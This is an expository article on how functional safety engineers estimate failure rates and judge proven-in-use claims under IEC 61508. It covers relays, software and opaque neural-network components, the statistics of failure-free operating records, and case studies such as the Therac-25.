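# Safety Assurance from Field Experience When Failure Mechanisms Are Unknown

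## Failure rates and the two ways of knowing them

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that covers equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the valve that shuts off a gas line or the circuit that cuts power to a machine when somebody steps too close. Engineers in this field have to estimate how often such equipment will fail, preferably before it goes into service. They can study how the equipment is built and work out how it could break down, or they can look at how often equipment of the same kind has failed in use. Usually they do some of both. The first method is mostly unavailable for components based on machine learning, so assessing them depends heavily on how much engineers can conclude from the second.

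In one emergency stop for a factory robot, a neural network processes images from an overhead camera and sends a signal when it detects a person nearby. The signal opens a relay, an electrically operated switch, which cuts the robot's power. The stop works only if both the network and the relay work. The relay's contacts can corrode, or weld together under a heavy current, and engineers understand these processes well. The network can fail to detect a person in plain view, and nobody can list in advance the circumstances in which it will. To decide whether the installation is safe enough, an assessor needs a failure rate for each component.

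### What counts as a failure

The emergency stop is a safety function, which means it is intended to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. This definition comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, repeats it unchanged.

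A dangerous failure stops a safety function from working or puts the system in a hazardous state. Welded relay contacts are a dangerous failure because the robot keeps its power when it should lose it. If the relay opens for no reason, the robot just halts, which the standards call a safe failure. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, many engineers dislike that term because a needless shutdown isn't safe. Ladkin (2013) points out in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* that the label depends on the system around the part. If a network reports a person who isn't there, a factory loses some production, but the same false alarm in a car could cause hard braking on a motorway.

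IEC 61508 also classifies failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from wear, corrosion or other physical degradation. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, the manufacture or a procedure, and it recurs whenever the same trigger does. If a relay fails because its contacts corrode, that is a random hardware failure. If the designer chose a relay rated for half the robot's current, the contacts are liable to weld in every copy of the installation, which is a systematic failure.

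The division has exceptions. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018) objects that stray photons can flip a bit in a memory chip, a random event that involves no degradation. The distinction still matters because engineers can calculate with a failure rate, and the rate of random failures may be predictable even though nobody can predict a single one with certainty (IADC Lexicon, *Random Failure*).

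### How rare is rare enough

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously. The limit is per hour for a function that works continuously or acts often, and per demand for one that acts only occasionally, where a demand is an occasion that calls for the function to act. The limits here are the upper ends of the bands in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*, with each hourly limit also converted into years.

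| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | As an interval | Probability of dangerous failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | one in 11 years | below 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | one in 114 years | below 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | one in 1,140 years | below 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | one in 11,400 years | below 10⁻⁴ |

The longer intervals make more sense for a fleet, because no single machine runs for 11,400 years. A fleet of 11,400 machines at the SIL 4 limit would have about one dangerous failure a year.

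We can estimate the per-demand figure from the hourly rate and the time between tests. A relay that seldom has to act can have welded contacts for months before anyone notices. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test the relay every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the chance that the relay is already broken when needed is about λT/2. Aschenbrenner (2009), in *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis*, puts the dangerous failure rate of one industrial safety relay at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. With one test a year (T = 8,760), the formula gives 1.75 × 10⁻⁶, the figure Aschenbrenner reports.

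The limits apply to the whole function, and each component uses up part of the allowance. Aschenbrenner's rule is that one module should take no more than a tenth of it. Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, which grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) describe it in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*.

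### Analysis

To calculate a rate for the relay, an engineer lists the ways each part of the circuit can fail (its failure modes), works out what each failure would do to the safety function, and looks up how often it happens. The engineer then adds up the rates of the failures that have the same effect. This is called a failure modes and effects analysis. The usual unit is the FIT, one failure per billion hours.

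A full analysis runs to many lines, which can be grouped by effect, as in the table below. Hettenbach (2019) calculated the rates for a relay module on the market, and the examples in the first column are typical of relays in general.

| Failure | Effect on the emergency stop | Rate (FIT) |
|---|---|---|
| Output opens unprompted, e.g. the coil wire breaks | Robot stops needlessly: safe | 41 |
| Output stays closed, e.g. the contacts weld | Robot keeps running: dangerous | 25 |
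| A part changes without affecting the output, e.g. a resistor drifts slightly | None | 20 |

The first two lines sum to 66 FIT, the module's total failure rate for the safety function. The assessor cares mostly about the second line, 25 FIT, which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or 2.5% of the maximum SIL 2 allows for the whole emergency stop.

An analysis of this kind also shows where to intervene. The relay that Aschenbrenner examined has three switching elements of different design, any of which can break the circuit. It also has a fuse that blows at 60% of the rated current to keep the contacts from welding, which nobody would have had reason to add if they knew only the overall failure rate.

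The number is less certain than its decimal places suggest, though. Aschenbrenner's stated assumptions include "All component failure modes are known" and constant failure rates, with wear-out excluded. Where the analysis has skipped a failure mode, Aschenbrenner counts half its rate as dangerous, which is more a convention than a finding. The input rates are also uncertain. GlobalSpec notes that data books give a considerable range for relays, then simply assumes one failure per relay per hundred years.

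### Counting

The other route starts from a field record: the logged operating time or uses of a component in real service, together with the failures observed. Dividing failures by hours or uses gives a failure rate. An engineer can calculate this rate without a circuit diagram or a theory of why relays fail. Judging how far to trust it when there are few failures, or none, requires statistics.

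A thousand modules like Hettenbach's, running day and night, accumulate 8.76 million hours in a year. At 25 FIT, they would produce 0.22 dangerous failures in that time, so observing a single failure would take four or five years on average.

Failure counts also provide little information about causes. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the electricity industry, searched the records of US nuclear plants to learn why relays fail. According to EPRI's *Plant Engineering* (2017), the databases recorded failures and their consequences well enough for statistics, but typically lacked the data on degradation factors that an investigator would need to identify the cause. So even for a device as familiar as a relay, a field record can supply a failure rate without identifying the failure mechanism, the physical or logical process by which the component fails.

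In practice, analysis relies on counting, and users can check its results against failures counted in the field. Manufacturers build their reliability databases from reported failures, warranty claims and returned products, as Lundteigen and Rausand describe. Much of an analysis therefore consists of failure counts for coils, contacts and resistors, which the engineer combines using the circuit diagram. Aschenbrenner expects fewer failures in the field than the calculation predicts, but instructs users whose own records show a rate higher than the calculated one to use the higher rate.

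### Software

According to the report from the Bureau of Indian Standards, engineers concentrated on random hardware failures while safety functions consisted of hardware alone, then turned to systematic ones as software took over more of the work. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* reproduces the IEC's own account, which holds that all software failures are systematic because software doesn't degrade. The IEC also says that engineers do not widely accept that ordinary reliability analysis can handle systematic behaviour, so in general they can demonstrate with numbers that a system meets its SIL limit only for random hardware failures.

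For software, the standard mostly controls the development process. The techniques on its checklists include modular design, restricted programming languages, formal verification and various kinds of testing, according to Lundteigen and Rausand. "SIL 2 software" means software whose developers used techniques suited to a SIL 2 function. The term does not refer to a measured failure rate. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, says that the standard deliberately replaces probabilities of systematic failure with a non-numerical quality called systematic capability, and that the subject is controversial. The controversy is understandable, because IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as a probability and software safety integrity as a part of it, so on paper the software has a probability that the standard sets no target for. RVS, the research group behind Ladkin's 2013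 paper, sees some confusion in this. The edition in force dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of its successor, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026.

Software can have a meaningful failure rate even though a program in a given state always produces the same output for the same input, because the inputs it receives vary by chance. A fault stays dormant until some situation triggers it, and how often that happens depends on the operational profile, which is the set of situations a component is exposed to in use and the frequency of each.

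Ladkin's 2013 paper gives an invented example of a temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure, in plants where extreme conditions are rare and lead to a shutdown. The maker then fits new peripheral chips, keeps the software, and sells the sensor to a plant that reaches those conditions for a few hours every day. There, the chips raise four error signals at once, the software runs out of space to log them, and the sensor fails dangerously about once a fortnight. SIL 1 would allow one such failure in a little over ten years. The fault had been in the software all along, so a software failure rate applies only to a particular program under a particular operational profile. A record from one profile may be worth very little under another.

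### A trained network

Control through the development process works when developers can write down what the software should do and then check the code against it. Salay and colleagues find that assumption throughout ISO 26262, which expects a complete specification and a check of each refinement against it. A trained network has no line-by-line specification. Its developers instead supply a set of examples, which is necessarily incomplete because the camera will capture people who aren't in it.

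Salay and colleagues ask "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" and suspect that no complete one exists, since rules capture human categories only in part. Developers could still write a partial specification. For instance, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall would remove some false detections, but it wouldn't help when the network misses a pedestrian.

The techniques on the checklists also fit poorly. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which Salay and colleagues examined, specified 34 techniques for individual units of software, and about 40% of them did not apply to a trained component. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes is irrelevant to a component with no variable names. Tests that check a component's behavior without looking inside it can be used unchanged, but other techniques, such as a step-by-step walk through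 the code, would need adapting.

Every number inside the network is on file, and an engineer can repeat every calculation it performs. But the calculations don't form a chain of reasoning that an assessor could check for errors, and nobody can use the numbers to list the images in which the network will fail to detect a person. The network is an opaque component, meaning one whose behaviour people cannot currently derive or check from its internal structure.

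The first two columns of the relay's table are easy to fill in for the network. It can report a person who isn't there, which is safe, or miss one who is, which is dangerous. Salay and colleagues similarly observe that whatever went wrong in training, the result is always an incorrect output for some input. The rate column stays empty because no handbook lists failure rates for the numbers in a network, which don't wear out, and no diagram shows how a fault in one of them would combine with the rest.

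Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that a trained component should still have a numerical target, because systematic faults very probably remain in it and good techniques exist for estimating how often they will take effect. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs, where the probability of missing a sign without warning should be at most 0.002. Fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 representative test images of stop signs would show, with 99.99% confidence, that the network meets this target.

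A miss probability of 0.002 per sign would meet the per-demand limit for SIL 2, but a car encounters stop signs too often for that limit to apply. At ten signs an hour, the car would miss one every 50 hours on average, a rate two thousand times the hourly limit for SIL 1. Kläs and colleagues note that other measures in the vehicle, such as a second source of information, commonly reduce the hazard further. If every miss were dangerous, those measures would have to catch all but one in two thousand for the car to reach SIL 1, the lowest level.

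## Estimating a failure rate from operation, and how low it can go

Suppose a factory has logged 3,000 occasions on which somebody walked up to the robot, and the network detected the person every time. Dividing failures by uses gives a miss probability of zero, which is not credible. Statisticians can instead calculate a plausible upper limit for the miss probability, but only if it makes sense to assign a failure probability to a fixed program, which some safety engineers deny.

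### Fixed programs and random inputs

Software failures are systematic, and Tudor (2015) concludes from this in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". If so, its reliability is either one or zero, and a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour has no meaning.

People who calculate software failure rates accept the premise. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that a program considered alone is just correct or incorrect. In service, though, its inputs vary by chance. If each one has a probability p of triggering a fault, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

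1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is very nearly 1 − exp(−Kpt), so the program has a failure rate of Kp per hour. For example, if ten people an hour approach a factory robot whose network misses one person in a million, the failure rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A Bernoulli process is a series of trials in which each trial has two possible outcomes, the probability of failure is the same every time, and no outcome depends on earlier ones. Coin tosses are the usual example. The counterpart for equipment that works continuously is the Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant average rate λ and the number in one period doesn't depend on the number in any other. Both are memoryless, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) explain in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. If the mean time to failure is 1,000 hours, the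 expected time remaining is still 1,000 hours after an hour without a failure.

Choosing what to count as one trial takes some care. The emergency stop's camera might take ten images a second, and a network that misses a person in one image will probably miss them in the next, because the two are nearly identical. The images therefore aren't independent trials, although separate occasions when someone approaches the robot might be.

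### Many faults, one rate

A real program probably has several faults, each with its own trigger. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives a reason why their combined failures should follow a Poisson process. For fault i, let Xᵢ(t) be the number of failures it causes in t hours, and let aᵢ be the average number of hours between them. Those intervals can follow any distribution, as long as they are independent. The total number of failures is X(t) = ΣXᵢ(t).

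Grigelionis published a theorem in 1963 about how such a sum behaves as the number of terms grows. If the sum of the individual rates 1/aᵢ approaches a fixed λ, and the chance that any particular fault appears in a given period shrinks towards zero, then X(t) approaches a Poisson process with rate λ, regardless of the pattern of each individual fault. Schäbe and Braband compare this to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent influences tends towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of each one.

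In practice, they say, the theorem requires four things:

- Something outside the software triggers its faults, in a way that engineers can treat as random.
- Each fault shows itself only rarely, and different faults do so independently.
- The triggering is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time.
- After a failure, somebody restarts the system and it carries on.

Stationarity excludes both ageing and updates, so a component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component. To apply the model to a field record, Schäbe and Braband also require the environment to be typical of the intended use, and the record to include every failure and all the time each unit was in or out of service. They think engineers can assume a Poisson process quite freely as long as assessors make sure these conditions hold.

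The theorem applies only if no single fault stands out. When one fault causes nearly all of a program's failures, their timing depends on what triggers that fault. A program that fails on a particular date doesn't fail at random, but a network that misses people in reflective jackets more or less does, because such people turn up more or less at random.

### The critics and the reply

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) call the Bernoulli model of software failure "fundamentally flawed". Their view has some institutional support. The committee behind DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, found no method whose results it could trust, although IEC 61508 accepts such statistics.

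Daniels and Tudor make most of their objections through examples. One program adds 1 to a counter at every run. It works 65,535 times in a row, then gives a wrong output because the counter returns to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. An operator who started it on 1 March 2016 would have had 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and a failure the next day. Daniels and Tudor also point out that a million copies running for an hour each accumulate as many hours as one copy running for a million hours, but provide no evidence that any copy will last two hours.

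Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that none of these cases meets the conditions of the model. A trial needs a defined starting state. If the software resets its memory before each run, the counter starts from zero each time and can't build up to its limit. If it doesn't, the runs aren't Bernoulli trials and shouldn't be analysed as such. The leap-year program takes the date as an input, so every future date lies outside the operational profile in the record. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call that a textbook sampling mistake and see no reason in it to give up statistical evidence.

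The point about unknown dependencies is harder to answer. Ladkin retells a case in which experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer had said that the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component relied on GPS timing signals. Ladkin answers that developers must know exactly what goes into their system. The developers of the emergency stop know that the network's input is the image, but nobody knows which features of the image affect its output, or therefore which changes in the factory would put it under a new profile.

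Ladkin regards a million trials of one copy as essentially the same as one trial each of a million copies. That seems right if every trial starts from the same reset state. The critics' objection about running time is reasonable for software that runs for weeks and accumulates data in memory, and the model's supporters can be just as strict about such software. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a SIL 3 function. One trial of an operating system runs from start-up to shut-down, so everything it receives in between, including the timing, counts as a single input. Such an input will almost never occur twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood don't see how the client could show that future use will match the record.

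The Bernoulli model may still fit a program with some memory. In another of their examples, a controller stores recent temperatures so it can respond when a reactor heats up too fast. An engineer can treat it as two programs in sequence, one that calculates how fast the temperature is rising and one that responds to that rate. The second program needs no memory, so the model fits.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. Littlewood and Strigini's favourite example is a reactor protection system, which may go a year between demands. They disagree mainly about how often real software meets the model's conditions, and whether the engineers who use the formulas will check that it does.

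### The upper bound

Suppose the conditions hold and a component has run for T hours without failing. If its true rate is λ, the probability of a record that clean is exp(−λT). To find the rate at which such a record would be a one-in-twenty event, we set

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T = 2.996/T, or about 3/T.

If the failure rate were higher than 3/T, the component would have had less than a 5% chance of running for T hours without a failure, so 3/T is the 95% confidence bound. Someone who applies this procedure to many components will set the bound too low in at most 5% of cases. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/T, because the calculation doesn't assign probabilities to rates.

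If the component failed once in T hours, the relevant probability is that of seeing no more than one failure:

exp(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05, so λ = 4.74/T.

For k failures, the left-hand side becomes the probability of at most k, and the solution is

λ = χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) / 2T,

where χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom, which any spreadsheet can supply.

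| Failures in T hours | Simple estimate | 95% upper bound | Bound divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00/T | – |
| 1 | 1/T | 4.74/T | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2/T | 6.30/T | 3.1 |
| 6 | 6/T | 11.84/T | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10/T | 16.96/T | 1.7 |

So ten failures are enough to estimate a rate fairly precisely, but with one or none the estimate is very uncertain. Safety engineers nearly always work with the low failure counts at the top of this table, since a component with ten dangerous failures would be unlikely to stay in service.

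T is the total operating time over all units. In a worked example in ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures*, 70 fans run for 200 hours each, 14,000 hours in total, and none fails. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which corresponds to a mean life of at least 4,700 hours. But no fan ran for more than 200 hours, so the test couldn't have shown whether the bearings wear out at 3,000 hours. The 4,700-hour figure depends entirely on assuming a constant failure rate. Daniels and Tudor's complaint about running time therefore applies to hardware as well.

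For a function that responds to demands, the same reasoning gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A bound of p = 10⁻³ requires 2,995 demands without a failure, and n is close to 3/p whenever p is small. After the factory's 3,000 approaches without a miss, we can therefore be 95% confident that the network's miss probability is below 10⁻³. At ten approaches an hour, those took only 300 hours, so the corresponding bound on the hourly failure rate is 3/300, or 10⁻² per hour, a thousand times the SIL 1 limit.

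The table below applies the formulas to the upper limit of each SIL, as Ladkin and Littlewood do, and also converts the hours into years for a single unit.

| Level | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% | One unit running continuously (95%) | Failure-free demands for the per-demand limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 30 |
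| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 30,000 |

A thousand units could accumulate the operating hours needed for SIL 2 in about four months, for SIL 3 in under three and a half years, and for SIL 4 in 34 years.

These are minimum figures. The equivalent table in IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, runs from 3 × 10⁶ to 3 × 10⁹ hours at 95% confidence. Its figures are ten times higher because they are based on the lowest failure rate in each SIL band, where a component would only just miss the next level up. If one module may use only a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate, as in Aschenbrenner's rule, the hours it needs also rise tenfold.

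### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

Schäbe and Braband ask what a field record would have shown before the first accident. They lack detailed usage data, so they assume that the eleven machines together accumulated 20 years of operation, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day. That comes to 100,000 treatments, and they assume that half of these took place before the first accident.

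On 2 June 1985, the day before that accident, an assessor would have had 50,000 treatments without a dangerous failure, which gives a 95% bound of 3/50,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ per treatment. By 17 January 1987 there had been six accidents in 100,000 treatments, which is also 6 × 10⁻⁵. The earlier record was only just compatible with this accident rate, since at that rate a run of 50,000 treatments without an accident would happen one time in twenty.

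To compare the record with IEC 61508, Schäbe and Braband count each treatment as one operating hour. This gives 50,000 hours, but SIL 1 requires 300,000. The simplification is generous, because if the machines worked eight-hour days, 50,000 treatments took about 20,000 hours, a fifteenth of the requirement. The standard's per-demand limits don't apply here, because they are for functions that act only occasionally, and each machine gave twenty treatments a day. An assessor who mistakenly counted treatments as demands would have concluded that the record met even SIL 4, which requires 30,000 demands.

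The record also violates the stationarity condition. Schäbe and Braband describe two software faults behind the accidents, both present from the start. One took effect only if the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. In the other, the program increased a variable by one instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable occasionally overflowed to zero, which made the program skip its safety checks.

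The keystroke fault, at least, must have become more likely to appear as staff gained experience. The timing of the accidents fits this: the record ends with the sixth accident, and the other five all fell in its second half. At a constant rate, the chance of that is 1 in 32. This is only suggestive, because the usage figures are assumed. The machines also changed. According to part II of Leveson and Turner's *Investigation*, the one at Yakima, Washington, was modified in September 1985 in response to an overdose at Hamilton, and it injured a patient that December. Strictly speaking, the assessor should have started a new count for that machine in September.

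### Even odds

A plant manager would probably want to know how likely the component is to get through the next year, which a confidence bound doesn't show. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises those probabilities using the operating record. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the calculation for an assessor who knows only that the component has run for T hours without failing.

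They represent ignorance by giving every rate the same weight. After the clean record, the weight on each rate λ is proportional to the chance that a component with that rate would have survived, which makes the probability density T × exp(−λT). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of exp(−λt) over that density:

∫ T exp(−λT) exp(−λt) dλ = T / (T + t).

Setting t equal to T gives one half, so a component that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of survival stays at or above 95% for only about the next 53 hours.

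Equal weights are an odd way to represent ignorance, since they make a rate between 1 and 2 failures an hour as plausible as one between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the assumption is rather unrealistic. They also tried a more common way to represent ignorance, but with no failures in the record it yields probabilities that don't add up to one. They argue that debating such details can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Equal weights also give the rate a 95% probability of being below 3/T, the same figure as the confidence bound, which supports their case. An assessor can justify a lower 95% bound from the same record only by bringing in other evidence that the component is good.

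In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is usually required to have a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit. Littlewood and Strigini quote an estimate that, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, which implies roughly 10⁸ flying hours. If every aircraft retired without a failure, the upper bound on the rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still thirty times the target, so no airline could confirm from its own record that it had met the target. The target is still reasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems and a 10% chance for each of them adds up.

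Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. They consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, so its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to observe one failure with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Systems that seldom have to act can be tested faster, because testers can present demands more often than they arise in operation. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would cover the same requirement. They consider this optimistic, since slow systems usually need longer for each input and someone must also check each answer. The approach does work for more modest targets. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station,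 only had to achieve a failure probability of no more than 10⁻³ per demand, because it had a hard-wired backup. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 reply, engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence through statistical testing.

### Fixing faults

Developers normally fix a fault when they find it, and it seems reasonable to trust a program with 130 fixes behind it more than its last few failure-free hours alone would justify. Statistical models called reliability growth models account for these fixes by extrapolating from the lengthening intervals between failures. Littlewood and Strigini think these models often give accurate predictions at modest levels of reliability.

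Their example is a command and control system under test. After 40 failures and fixes, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 6,380 units. After 130 failures, the mean had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units, but total testing time had risen nearly twelvefold, to 74,364.

Fixing faults improves reliability less and less because faults differ in how often they take effect. Those triggered frequently show up early and get fixed, so later fixes remove faults that rarely took effect. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain very many such faults, and finding them one at a time takes too long to be practical.

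Butler and Finelli used a published experiment with six programs to estimate how long it would take to debug software to the reliability an aircraft needs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required level, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that handles ten inputs a second. On that trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Nobody knows whether such a line stays straight over twelve orders of magnitude, but it would have to bend sharply downwards to make these times practical.

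A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program. Most growth models assume that every fix succeeds, or average out the effects of those that don't. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that a fix to a safety-critical program did no harm is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. The assessor must then use 3/T again, with T counted from the last fix.

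### Adding redundancy

Engineers achieve very low hardware failure rates by combining unreliable parts. The analogous method for software is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and have the versions vote on the output. Suppose there are three versions, each gives a wrong answer with probability p, and the system fails when at least two are wrong. If the versions fail independently, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² for small p. Butler and Finelli take p = 10⁻⁶, which testers can verify. The system's failure probability is then about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, which at one run a second gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

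All of this improvement comes from assuming that the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance of a failure within an hour could be anywhere up to about 10⁻². Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

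One explanation is that separate programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe another, which would apply even if the teams had nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. In the emergency stop, any network using the same camera would have difficulty detecting a worker in grey overalls against a grey wall.

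Measuring how often versions fail together, instead of assuming independence, takes as long as testing the whole system directly, because the joint failure rate has to be about as low as the system's target. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and two fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. After a hundred years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is over three hundred times too low.

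Redundancy still helps. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton's analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, in which voting among three versions cut failures by a factor of five to nine on average. But an engineer who can verify a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and needs 10⁻⁹ requires an improvement by a factor of ten thousand.

### Later views

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic message was still valid after twenty years. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing feasible, so the main doubts were now about other matters, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the test results can be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B.

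They also pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed limit below which nobody could verify software, although other writers had commonly credited them with one, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. An assessor can support a claim together with a level of confidence in it, and how strong the claim and the confidence can be depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They said that if they were rewriting the paper, the main change would be a greater emphasis on confidence.

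Airliners are the obvious counterexample, because they seem to have reached extremely low failure rates. Another message in the *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* thread infers from Boeing's accident statistics that the critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The 3/T formula gives about the same rate for a few hundred million hours.

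Daniels and Tudor draw a stronger conclusion from nearly thirty years of service, that following the standard is enough. They report that no airliner in passenger service has been lost in that time because software developed under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements. Their conclusion depends partly on counting only failures of that kind, which leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. By their own account, the software in those crashes did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. A field record of dangerous failures would have to include both crashes.

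In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini accept that the airliners' record is extraordinarily impressive, but point out that arguing from thirty years of experience is itself a statistical argument, and that nobody has worked out how strong it is. More importantly, the aircraft accumulated that experience after entering service, and Littlewood and Strigini still hold that some levels of reliability are impossible to demonstrate in advance. For systems that need such levels, they wrote in 2011 that the remaining options are to deploy them with limited confidence, not deploy them, or set a less strict requirement for the early years of operation. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't try to settle by claiming more than the evidence supports.

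## What safety standards accept as proven in use

Several safety standards let engineers claim that a component is proven in use, meaning that its field record shows it is safe enough for a stated purpose. Andy Loebl assessed such a claim for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) reports that a company and its partner wanted to use their software in new American power reactors, and argued that it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One copy running continuously for fifty years would accumulate 438,000 hours. By the 3/T formula, that puts the failure rate below about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence, which meets the SIL 1 limit but not the SIL 2 limit. More copies would give a tighter bound. But the main standards all require more than operating hours, and the number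 of hours they require varies widely.

### Hardware in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 treats random hardware failures and systematic failures separately and offers more than one route for dealing with each. Route names end in H for hardware or S for systematic.

Route 1H uses the safe failure fraction, the share of a part's failures that are safe or trigger a built-in diagnostic. The higher the fraction, the less redundancy the designer has to provide. Hettenbach's relay module has no diagnostics, and 41 FIT of its failures out of 66 are safe, which gives a fraction of 62%. As O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* points out, the 2010 edition stressed that only failures that force a safe state count as safe. Counting the 20 FIT of failures with no effect as safe too would raise the fraction to 71% without any change to the relay.

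Route 2H, introduced in 2010, drops the safe failure fraction and instead requires a minimum level of redundancy and failure data from users. According to PTQ (2024), a refining industry magazine, a SIL 1 function needs no redundancy, and neither does a SIL 2 function that acts only occasionally. Other SIL 2 functions and all SIL 3 functions must still work after one hardware fault, and SIL 4 functions must still work after two. The factory's emergency stop acts about ten times an hour, so at SIL 2 it would need a second relay.

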